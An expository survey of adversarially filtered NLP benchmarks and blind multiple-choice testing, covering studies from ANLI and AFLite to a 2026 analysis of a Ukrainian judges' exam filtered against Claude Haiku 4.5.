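Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, pointed out that a new model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it doesn't make fewer. This gives developers an incentive to aim for different mistakes, which they could do by avoiding the text on which the filtering model was pretrained, for example. ANLI already showed signs of the problem. After training on the same data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points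 on round 1, which workers had written against BERT, but by less than one point on each of the rounds written against RoBERTa.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), again including Bowman, measured the effect systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 pretrained language models, with about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to filter four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation items, then scored all 18 models on every filtered set. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model for filtering and testing.

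Filtering lowered almost every model's score, and stronger filtering models generally lowered scores further. On the full MultiNLI evaluation set, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent. After filtering with the strongest filtering model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent. A few of the weakest models scored slightly higher with stronger filtering models, perhaps because weak filtering models leave in the items that simple rules of thumb get wrong, and the weakest models rely on those rules.

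Filtering also hurt a model's performance more when that same model had done the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on its own filtered set, and none rose. The copy used for filtering and the copy being tested were fine-tuned separately, so the disadvantage must come largely from their shared pretraining.

Filtering with strong models also scrambled the order of the other models on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the two common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on which model had filtered the items. Phang and colleagues suggested that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining items may be so hard that every model is close to guessing. In either case, the rankings are a poor guide to which model is better. On MultiNLI, the scores fell into a band of about ten points just above chance,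 where a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

The researchers also measured how often annotators agreed on the surviving items. Five annotators had labeled each SNLI and MultiNLI evaluation item, and an item needed at least three matching labels to enter the dataset, so the minimum agreement was 60 percent. Average agreement on MultiNLI was 88.5 percent before filtering, 75.4 percent after filtering with RoBERTa-Large and 73.2 percent after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. Among the items that AFLite deleted in its first round, agreement was about 91 percent for nearly every filtering model. A stronger filter therefore leaves a larger share of items that are ambiguous, mislabeled or easy to misread, and accuracy against a single official label is a poor way to score them. Using several filtering models together might make the rankings fairer, but the researchers thought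 it would not solve this problem, because filtering with any of the models left a higher share of disputed items.

Their evidence on human-written items was more limited, because few such datasets exist. They trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance, but the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the model that workers had written the items against, scored clearly below chance.

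### Whether a harder test is a valid one

Bowman and Dahl argued that finding items which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A valid test of reading has to cover the full range of reading skills, including those that models already have. Filtering removes items that test what the filtering model does well, so a later model could lose one of those skills without its score falling. Writing items against a live model can also distort the mix of skills tested, because workers return to approaches that have fooled the model. In round 1 of ANLI, 38 percent of the items that Nie and colleagues examined involved numbers, mostly dates and ages.

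They accepted that existing benchmarks were too easy and full of artifacts. They proposed writing better items, checking labels more thoroughly and making test sets much larger, since easy items do little to distinguish two good models. They estimated, optimistically, that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars. They thought periodic adversarial contests could be useful alongside an ordinary benchmark.

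Kiela and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. They proposed writing questions against groups of different models, scoring new models on all earlier rounds so that old skills still counted, and adding ordinary test sets. They wrote that "obviously, we can't" account for models that do not exist yet, but thought that current models taken together were probably a reasonable stand-in. Phang and colleagues' results suggest that how well this works depends heavily on which models are in the group.

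*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) is the strongest experimental reply to the worry that writing items against a live model narrows a dataset. Over 20 rounds, crowd workers wrote 11,000 hypotheses about ten passages in each of three conditions: with no model, with a model that never changed, and with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts separately wrote about 1,000 test items without a model.

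For the first four rounds, ordinary writing produced the best training data. By the end, training on items written against the regularly updated model led to 26 percent fewer errors than training on ordinary items. Those items also had a more varied vocabulary and resembled one another less. A model shown only the hypothesis scored 69.7 percent on them, compared with 75.4 percent on the ordinary items. Always guessing the larger of the two classes would have scored about 55 percent, so many artifacts had survived 20 rounds.

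This is good evidence that many rounds can broaden a dataset instead of narrowing it, at least for ten passages. It does not show whether such items make a fair test, because Wallace and colleagues used them as training data and evaluated the trained models on a test set written without a model. The advantage also disappeared on HANS and MultiNLI, where all three kinds of training data gave similar scores. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), inspired by Bowman and Dahl, later analyzed repeated rounds in general terms.

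ANLI lasted longer than most of its contemporaries. In November 2024, *Lost in Inference* reported that even the largest models tested scored no higher than 70 percent on ANLI, but substantially higher on the other inference benchmarks.

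## Why a filter cannot guarantee a clean benchmark (2021–2026)

Scores on most filtered benchmarks rose faster than on ANLI. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, collected the figures for six of them. Within a year or two of release, the best score had risen from 47 to 94 percent on ReCoRD, a reading test, from 69 to 92 on αNLI, a test of plausible explanations, and from 79 to 90 on WinoGrande. They described an arms race, in which designers filter more aggressively and developers respond with larger models. We can't tell from the scores alone whether those models had found subtler shortcuts or learned the skill being tested. There are general reasons to doubt that a better filter would have produced a benchmark that lasted, though they depend on different assumptions and some are much weaker than others.

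### What a failed blind test leaves open

A blind score is only a lower bound, because a better model might find cues that this one missed. Chandak and colleagues express this with total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the partial input under each label. The highest blind accuracy that any classifier could reach is

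$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Nobody knows how to compute this distance for ordinary language, and a filter that makes one classifier fail does not limit how well the next one can do.

The argument establishes that a gap is possible, but it can't be used to estimate the gap's size. On SNLI, the lower bound rose only from 67.0 percent with fastText to 72.0 percent with RoBERTa, so the simplest tool had already found most of what later tools found. HellaSwag was different, because BERT-Base proved a poor substitute for BERT-Large.

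Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, pointed out a second gap. A blind test can only find cues that lie within one part of the input. To show what it misses, they added a code word to every premise in SNLI and another to every hypothesis, so that the two words together gave away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
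|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so it does not predict the label on its own. A model that reads both sentences can look up the answer without understanding either one, and no test that hides one sentence will reveal this.

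They then looked for cues of this kind in the real SNLI by giving BERT the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone to 74.6 percent, a gain that amounts to 15 percent of the items the hypothesis-only version had missed. For one such item, with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly chose "contradiction" when given the extra word "camera", apparently because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues count all of this as artifact because the extra noun looks useless to people. I think that is too strict in some cases. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys, so the noun is weak but real evidence.

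In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), Shashwat Goel, one of Chandak's co-authors, writing as shash42, disputes the common reply that a shortcut does no harm if current models don't use it. He argues that developers will train and tune their systems to raise the score, and that this will lead the systems to the easiest route to a higher score even if nobody intends it.

His example is PostTrainBench, which is meant to track progress toward AI systems that improve themselves. An AI agent gets ten hours on one GPU to train a small model to do better on a given task. The two leading agents when he wrote, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, usually trained the small model on reasoning text from a stronger model. A frontier lab has no stronger model to copy from, so success with this method is weak evidence of progress toward self-improvement.

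Goel advises designers to search for shortcuts themselves before release, for example by training small models on similar items or asking a coding agent to look for exploits. This gives a better lower bound on how much of the benchmark shortcuts can solve, though he accepts that it cannot find every shortcut.

### Why writers leave cues in single words

A dataset could in principle have no cues left for a stronger model to find. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explained why this is unlikely when people write the items. They called a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, the condition is

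$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5\quad\text{for every feature }x_i$$

Film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive. But the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader judges the sentence as a whole. To meet the condition, a dataset would need "amazing" to appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so that the word alone would not help a model predict whether a review is positive.

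To model a biased writer, Gardner and colleagues imagined someone drawing examples from a pool that meets the condition. Whenever an example has "amazing" and a negative label, the writer rejects it with probability $r_i$ and draws again. Half of the examples with "amazing" are positive, and the writer keeps all of those. Of the negative half, the writer keeps a fraction $1-r_i$. The share of positive labels among the examples with "amazing" is then

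$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r_i)}=\frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

A writer who rejects one in five ends up with 55.6 percent positive. Collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't bring that figure back toward 50. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as the usual test statistic for a proportion shows:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of examples with the word. At 55.6 percent, $z$ is about 1.1 for 100 examples, which could easily be luck, and about 11 for 10,000 examples, which is too large to be luck. Hiring more writers helps if their biases differ, because different biases partly cancel out, but it doesn't help with biases they share, such as those from the instructions.

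When Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, with a strict correction for checking 28,000 words, they found many more biased words than earlier studies had. These included common words, with "for" and "to" leaning slightly toward "neutral" and "there" and "near" leaning slightly toward "entailment". Models had learned these biases too. When an SNLI-trained model was given one word at a time, its probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this result may not hold for whole sentences.

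Filtering does reduce these biases. The researchers found that a subset of SNLI, selected by an existing method for finding items that are ambiguous to a model during training, had far fewer biased words than a random subset of the same size. But in SNLI, a word like "nobody" almost always signals a contradiction. A filter can remove that cue only by deleting nearly every item that contains the word, and then the benchmark no longer tests whether a model understands it.

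The argument's weak point is its assumption that every such correlation is a flaw. Gardner and colleagues give a counterexample from grammar, where the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. After the verb "have", a phrase that starts with "of" belongs to the verb only in archaic or odd English. This correlation is a fact about the language, and a dataset that removed it would need many odd sentences.

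### Balancing too little and balancing too much

Even a dataset that meets the single-word condition can contain shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a four-item training set for judging whether a phrase is positive:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get all four right by memorizing the word pairs. Given "not very good", it will then match "very good" and answer "positive".

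Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn from this dataset. It would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, so that "very good" is positive half the time. Schwartz and Stanovsky make this point with XOR, a logical function with the same structure, and then generalize it. If the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words removes all the signal, because each whole text is one of those combinations. They argue that adversarial filtering with ever stronger models approaches the same result, since each stronger model detects larger combinations and the filter deletes whatever that model can predict.

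No real filter comes close to that extreme. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a point in between, where the shortcuts are gone and the useful signal remains, and whether an algorithm could find it. The argument is stronger for training data than for tests. A model that has learned English elsewhere doesn't need to learn anything from the test items, so a test doesn't need learnable patterns as long as each item has one right answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models few or no training examples from the benchmark.

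Their other objection is that some of these correlations are worth having. A sensible system asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was would have said Joe Biden, unless the context called for a different answer, such as Donald Trump for 2019 or Josiah Bartlet for the first season of *The West Wing*. People constantly fill in missing context with the most likely assumption, and common sense consists largely of these defaults, such as that people like getting presents and that elephants are taller than zebras. A filter that deletes whatever a model can predict from defaults will delete much of this knowledge. This is a serious objection for a test of common sense, but it matters less for a test of reading, where the designers want to know whether the model used the passage and a default answer is a knowledge-based shortcut.

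### Rebound by selection

A benchmark built from one model's mistakes understates that model's ability, so it can exaggerate later progress even if it contains no shortcuts. In Goel's example, a model answers a random 70 percent of the questions correctly, and the designers keep the 30 percent it got wrong. That model scores zero at launch, and a second model that is no better, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, then scores 70 percent.

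Goel calls these assumptions a "grave sin", because models tend to fail on the same items. Let both models have accuracy $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between one model being right on an item and the other being right on it. The second model's expected score on the items that the first one missed is

$$p\,(1-\rho)$$

With $p=0.7$, the rebound is 70 percent when $\rho=0$, 35 percent when $\rho=0.5$ and nothing when $\rho=1$.

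One source of correlation is that some items are harder than others. Suppose that, out of 100 items, every current model solves 60, none solves 20, and each model has an even chance on each of the other 20. A model scores 70 on average, as before. Filtering removes the 60 easy items and about 10 of the uncertain ones, leaving the 20 that no current model solves and about 10 uncertain ones. An equally good model would get about 5 of those 30 right, or 17 percent, and so would the filtering model if it generated a new, independent set of answers.

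The rebound mainly distorts comparisons between the filtering model's launch score and later scores. Two later models that are equally unlike the filtering model get the same boost, so comparing them is fairer, but a close relative of the filtering model will be at a disadvantage, as Phang and colleagues found. Designers can also measure the effect by scoring a held-out model of about the same ability at launch. Its result is a better baseline than the filtering model's zero.

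Goel's more general advice is to find out what distinguishes the items that survive filtering from those that are removed. Progress on the benchmark will mostly reflect improvement in whatever the surviving items distinctively test, which may or may not be the ability the benchmark is named after.

### How label errors pile up

One thing that distinguishes surviving items is that more of them have wrong answer keys. Take a benchmark of 1,000 items, 40 of which have label errors. The filter deletes every item on which the filtering model agrees with the key. On a mislabeled item, a good model usually gives the right answer and so disagrees with the key. Say that it matches a wrong key 10 percent of the time. The filter then removes 4 of the 40 bad items and keeps 36, while the number of sound items that survive depends on how good the model is:

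| | Model solves 80% of sound items | Model solves 95% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items left | 192 | 48 |
| Mislabeled items left | 36 | 36 |
| Total left | 228 | 84 |
| Share mislabeled | 16% | 43% |
| Score of a model that is always right | 84% | 57% |

The error rate was 4 percent before filtering. A stronger filtering model leaves a higher error rate because it removes more sound items but hardly any more bad ones. In the right-hand column, a model that never makes a mistake scores 57 percent, so any model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the benchmark's errors.

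The exact numbers depend on the assumption that the filtering model matches 10 percent of the wrong keys. A model would match more of them if it had seen the benchmark's answers during training or shared the item writers' misconceptions. But even if it matched half, the stronger filter would leave 20 bad items among 68, or 29 percent. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on filtered MultiNLI, which fits this pattern, although disputed items are not always mislabeled.

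Unlike the other problems, this one can be fixed in a straightforward way, by rechecking the items that survive the filter. Checking the 84 remaining items is much less work than checking all 1,000. But it requires checkers who can tell a wrong answer key from a hard question, and they become harder to find as models approach expert level.

### What repeated rounds can achieve

Zellers and colleagues had hoped to stay ahead of models by building a new version of a benchmark whenever the old one fell. Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt studied an idealized form of this in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. Let $D$ be the full range of items that matter and $D_0$ the starting dataset. Each round has three steps:

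1. Developers train a model $h_t$ whose error rate on the current dataset $D_t$ is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Annotators find the items in $D$ that $h_t$ gets wrong.
3. The organizers mix those items with the starting dataset and the errors from all earlier rounds, which gives $D_{t+1}$.

At the end, the models vote on each item and the majority answer counts.

If developers could fit every dataset perfectly, three rounds would be enough, because no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. At most one of the three models could be wrong on any item, so their majority vote would always be correct.

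Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5 percent and the starting dataset is representative. In the second round, the first model's errors make up half of the data. The second model may get 5 percent of that data wrong, and so at most 10 percent of the first model's errors. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.5 percent of all items. Similar reasoning applies to the third model, so the error of the vote after three rounds is on the order of $\epsilon^2$ rather than $\epsilon$.

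Further rounds may bring no further improvement. As the organizers add more parts to the mixture, each part carries less weight, and a new model can again make the errors that an earlier round corrected while keeping its overall error below $\epsilon$. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, the error of the vote never falls below $\epsilon^2/8$, no matter how many rounds the organizers run or how they weight them.

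With $\epsilon$ at 5 percent, that floor is about 0.03 percent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect models to get stuck at a high error rate. It also proves only that a bad sequence of models exists. To see how often stalling happens, the researchers simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and 50 times on SNLI. They used only items that one fixed model had classified correctly, so perfect accuracy was possible, but the votes never reached it. On CIFAR-10, extra rounds didn't help, because runs that started badly stayed bad, while those that started well stayed good. This doesn't contradict the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw over 20 rounds, since their models were still making far more errors than the theoretical minimum.

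Label errors make the problem worse. Suppose a fraction $\delta > \epsilon$ of the items have random labels. No model can predict random labels, so, as in the 1,000-item example, these items keep turning up among the errors and the organizers keep adding them to the dataset. The researchers proved that they come to make up a substantial, constant share of the dataset for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\epsilon$.

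A more elaborate design reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$, and the researchers showed that it cannot guarantee anything better. The organizers run three rounds, treat the resulting vote as a single model, collect its errors, and start another three rounds from the enlarged dataset. They do this three times, then combine the three resulting models in a final vote. This requires nine rounds of training and data collection, which have to happen one after another. When the paper appeared, no known study had run more than 20 rounds of any kind.

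The theory assumes that annotators find every type of error a model makes, so real projects will probably do worse. It also measures a benchmark's quality by the models that developers build with it. The theorems therefore don't rule out a benchmark that stops improving models but still measures them accurately.

### Whether rankings hold when scores do not

Hardt has since become a prominent defender of a limited role for benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they worked because models tend to keep their ranking from one dataset to another even when their accuracy changes. On this view, rankings are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks, and an absolute score such as 90 percent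 should be given little weight.

His best evidence comes from image classification. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt used noisy web images to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Transfer to practical tasks is less reliable. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer* (2023) tested six real-world image collections, with tasks such as detecting melanoma and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On four of them, among designs newer than VGG, a 2014 network, ten points of extra ImageNet accuracy went with less than half a point of improvement. Even if the ranking held on those four, differences that small would have little practical importance.

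Hardt's group also argues that label errors don't necessarily change how a benchmark ranks models. Its summary for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect one label per item and cover more items. Bowman and Dahl had wanted ten labels per item. But the group's advice is about ordinary data collection. A filter keeps items because a model disagreed with the answer key, so label errors in a filtered set are not rare, and they are correlated with models' answers. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with strong models scrambled the rankings on SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stability of ImageNet rankings is not a reason to discount that result.

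Hardt himself thinks rankings may be less stable for language models than they were for earlier models. Developers train on different and often secret data, so one model may have seen far more material like the test than another. He compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared the rankings of 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ANLI. It measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half. For the models as released, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of pairs on average. Even between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau was only 0.55.

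The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data before testing it. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88 percent of model pairs in the same order, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This is strong evidence that unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement. It is less clear what the new rankings measure, because fine-tuning on a benchmark's training data also teaches its statistical shortcuts, as it did with BERT on SWAG. The rankings may partly reflect how well models learn any predictive pattern in a dataset, including shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues call the quantity "model potential" and recommend it to people who plan to adapt a model to their own task.

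Their method needs training data and the ability to fine-tune every model, which rules out many benchmarks and leading commercial systems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training data by adapting each model with reinforcement learning at test time. This brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together.

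Rankings also depend on how the test is run. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) rescored models on cybersecurity benchmarks with one standard procedure. On one benchmark, MMLU-CS, the model Gemma-4 rose six places and Primus-Nemotron fell seven. Resampling the questions 5,000 times showed that these large shifts were not due to the choice of questions. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when they had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list.

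Hardt also warns that when a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, the order depends more on irrelevant details as the tasks become more varied. Adding a few weak models to a popular leaderboard can change which strong model comes first. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) says he believes benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

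## Multiple-choice exams answered without the question (2024–2026)

Unlike the classifiers in most early blind tests, large language models don't need training on a benchmark's own items. A researcher can show a model only the four answer options from an exam question and ask which one is right.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer choices without the questions from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt included 5 to 25 worked examples. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 33 points for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. Larger models tended to do better.

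The researchers then tested three explanations, starting with memorization. They kept the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that had memorized the answer's letter could get it right. The models scored about the same as the majority baseline. This test would miss a model that remembered the answer's wording but not its letter.

The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately, so they must have been comparing the options. For example, a model might notice that three options are odd numbers and one is even.

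The third explanation was that models infer the missing question. The researchers had each model guess the question from the options and then answer its own guess, which was about as accurate as answering directly from the options. They checked 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had guessed an answerable question and picked the official answer. In 42 percent of them, the guess meant the same as the real question, and a model that infers the question this way is arguably not taking a shortcut.

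Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, blame contamination instead. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on test items from 15 MMLU subjects, its blind accuracy rose from 30.8 to 63.1 percent on those subjects, but only from 27.7 to 36.5 percent on 15 others. This shows that contamination can produce high blind scores, but not that it produced those of released models. The smaller rise on the other subjects also suggests that the model learned some general cues.

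Models' ability to answer without seeing the question matters in practice when a test measures whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data and then tested the model on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. Three other models that saw only the options scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent, and all three answered the same 405 questions (31.8 percent) correctly. That overlap would be about 1.6 percent if they had guessed at random ($0.25^3$), and about 14 percent if they had the same accuracies but their successes were unrelated, so they were probably using many of the same cues. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so contamination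 is unlikely to explain its score.

O'Brien and colleagues deleted the 405 questions and called the other 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. Their most strictly filtered model, when given the questions, scored 49.1 percent on the deleted items and 34.7 percent on the rest, so the full benchmark had overstated its knowledge. WMDP-Bio Robust still includes questions that only two of the three models solved blind. The three models' blind scores on the 868 remaining questions, calculated from the published figures, are between 27 and 34 percent.

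### A judges' exam filtered against one model

A filter like this may leave cues that a stronger model can use. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured how many were left in an exam for Ukrainian judges. In July 2024, the country's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published 11,990 usable questions, each with four options and an official answer, to test candidates for the appeal courts. One is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the civil code. One wrong option has "various" instead of "minor", and another has the wrong kind of intellectual property right. Someone who knew the code well could pick the right option without seeing the question.

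Simple rules score poorly on this exam. Always answering A scores 28.9 percent, and picking the option with the most words scores 30.1 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 38.3 percent without seeing the questions.

Ovcharov checked whether the correct options were quotations by searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for each option's opening words. In 19.6 percent of items, the search found exactly one option, which was correct 65.1 percent of the time. Counting every other item as wrong gives a score of 12.8 percent, and Ovcharov concludes that quotation is not the explanation. But guessing on the other items would raise the score to about 33 percent, so quotation could account for part of Haiku's result. A sample of about 200 items provides better evidence against this explanation. When the correct option was a quotation, Haiku did somewhat better and Claude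 Sonnet 4.6 somewhat worse, but both differences were small enough to be chance.

The filter works as follows:

1. Show Haiku the four options in a random order, without the question, and ask for one letter.
2. Do this eight times, drawing a new random order each time.
3. Remove the item if Haiku chooses the official answer five or more times. Random guessing would do this for 2.7 percent of items.

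Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while guessing would achieve this on fewer than one item on average. The leak was therefore concentrated in a minority of items, which is the best case for a filter. After Ovcharov also dropped nine items with too few readable answers, 8,128 remained, or 67.8 percent of the exam.

On those items, Haiku scored 20.4 percent blind, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5 percent.

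The filter did remove items that other models could answer without the question. On a sample of 200 removed items, 11 of the 12 held-out models tested in August 2026 scored between 51.8 and 78.9 percent blind. Combining the removed and surviving items in their original proportions gives a rough blind score for the exam before filtering. GPT-5.6's score fell only nine points from about 60 percent after filtering, while the score of Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, fell from about 38 percent to 24. The filter worked for models about as strong as Haiku or weaker, but not for GPT-5.6.

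### Correcting for answer position

A model can score above 25 percent blind without using the content of the options. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92 percent of the surviving items, and A is correct on 29 percent of them. It scored 29.2 percent, more than most of the stronger models, almost entirely because it answered A so often.

To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated what each model's habit would earn by itself. If $q_j$ is the share of the model's answers at position $j$, and $g_j$ is the share of correct answers at that position, the expected score is

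$$h=\sum_j q_j\,g_j$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, this comes to 28.7 percent. Subtracting it from the blind score leaves an excess of half a point. In November 2026, Ovcharov added six more models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are some of the results on all the surviving items, in percent, with small rounding differences:

| Model | Blind score | Expected from habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
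| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 24.2 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 25.0 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filtering model) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

None of the other held-out models had an excess above 1.6 points. Only four of the 18, from three companies, could still gain much from the options alone.

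A second method confirmed the result for three models on 400 of the surviving items. Ovcharov moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content is right only as often as it picks the position holding the answer, so its four accuracies add up to 100 percent, however strongly it favors one position. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2 percent of the time when the answer was at A and 65.0 percent when it was at D, and its four scores added up to 142.7. GPT-5.6 did about equally well in every position, and its scores added up to 200.9. For Nova Pro, an Amazon model, the sum was 108.5, too close to 100 to count as evidence of a leak.

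*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary tests, with the question included. Its statistical model estimates ability and position preference together from 189 language models' answers to 31,554 items. The ability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots.

### Why the filtering model scores below chance

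On many items, Haiku picks the same option in almost any order the options are listed. The filter removes the items where that option is correct, because Haiku gets them right nearly every time, and keeps the items where it is wrong. In the full exam, Haiku missed 29.3 percent of items on all eight attempts, compared with the 10 percent expected from random guessing. If Haiku consistently picks a wrong option on 18 of every 100 surviving items and guesses randomly on the other 82, it will score about 20.5 percent, which is very close to its actual score.

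The filter also lowers the scores of other models that tend to choose the same options as Haiku, because it keeps items where both choose the same wrong answer and removes items where both choose the right one. Ten of the 12 held-out models tested in August chose the same option as Haiku between 42 and 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for unrelated guesses. GPT-5.6 matched Haiku only 34.9 percent of the time, and the filter lowered its score the least among models that read the options.

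Across the 12 models, agreement with Haiku had a correlation of 0.89 with the gap in blind score between removed and surviving items. The correlation falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly ignored the options. With 11 models that is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier finding by Phang and colleagues that models drop in the rankings on sets they filtered themselves.

The same effect may distort scores even when models see the question. In that setting, Haiku beat Nova Pro by 80.5 to 73.9 percent on the removed items but trailed it by half a percentage point on the remaining ones. These samples are small, so the reversal could be due to chance. But if the effect is real, publishing only the filtered exam would hide Haiku's advantage on the full one.

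### Whether the models remembered the exam

The questions and answers had been online since July 2024, so the strongest models may have seen them in training. One of Ovcharov's two checks for this used GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023. Its excess was only 1.2 points, which could mean either that contamination raised the stronger models' scores or that GPT-4o is simply a weaker model.

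In the other, more direct check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it. The examiner invents the wrong options, so a model can't derive their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6 percent of the hidden options almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4 percent, which suggests that both had seen some of the exam. But neither model was better at answering those items blind than the rest, with estimated differences of −3 points for Gemini and −5 for GPT-5.4.

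This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that memory isn't the main cause. The margins of error allow for an advantage of up to 14 points on the remembered items, and Ovcharov reports no such check for GPT-5.6, which has the largest excess.

More reasoning doesn't explain the blind scores either. When Ovcharov told Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step, its score with the question rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Its blind score rose from 34.3 to 38.8 percent, which could be random variation. DeepSeek R1 wrote more than a thousand tokens of reasoning per item, but its blind score stayed close to that of random guessing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise found that much longer reasoning did not significantly improve blind accuracy for three commercial models.

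Ovcharov conjectures that blind scores will keep rising as models improve, but the evidence is limited. Among 11 held-out models, blind accuracy on the surviving items correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on a separate set of items that included the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 account for most of that correlation, since the other nine models' blind scores lie within about three points of one another. The study covers one exam and one filtering model, so it shows that this kind of filter can fail badly against a stronger model, but not that every such filter will. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test.

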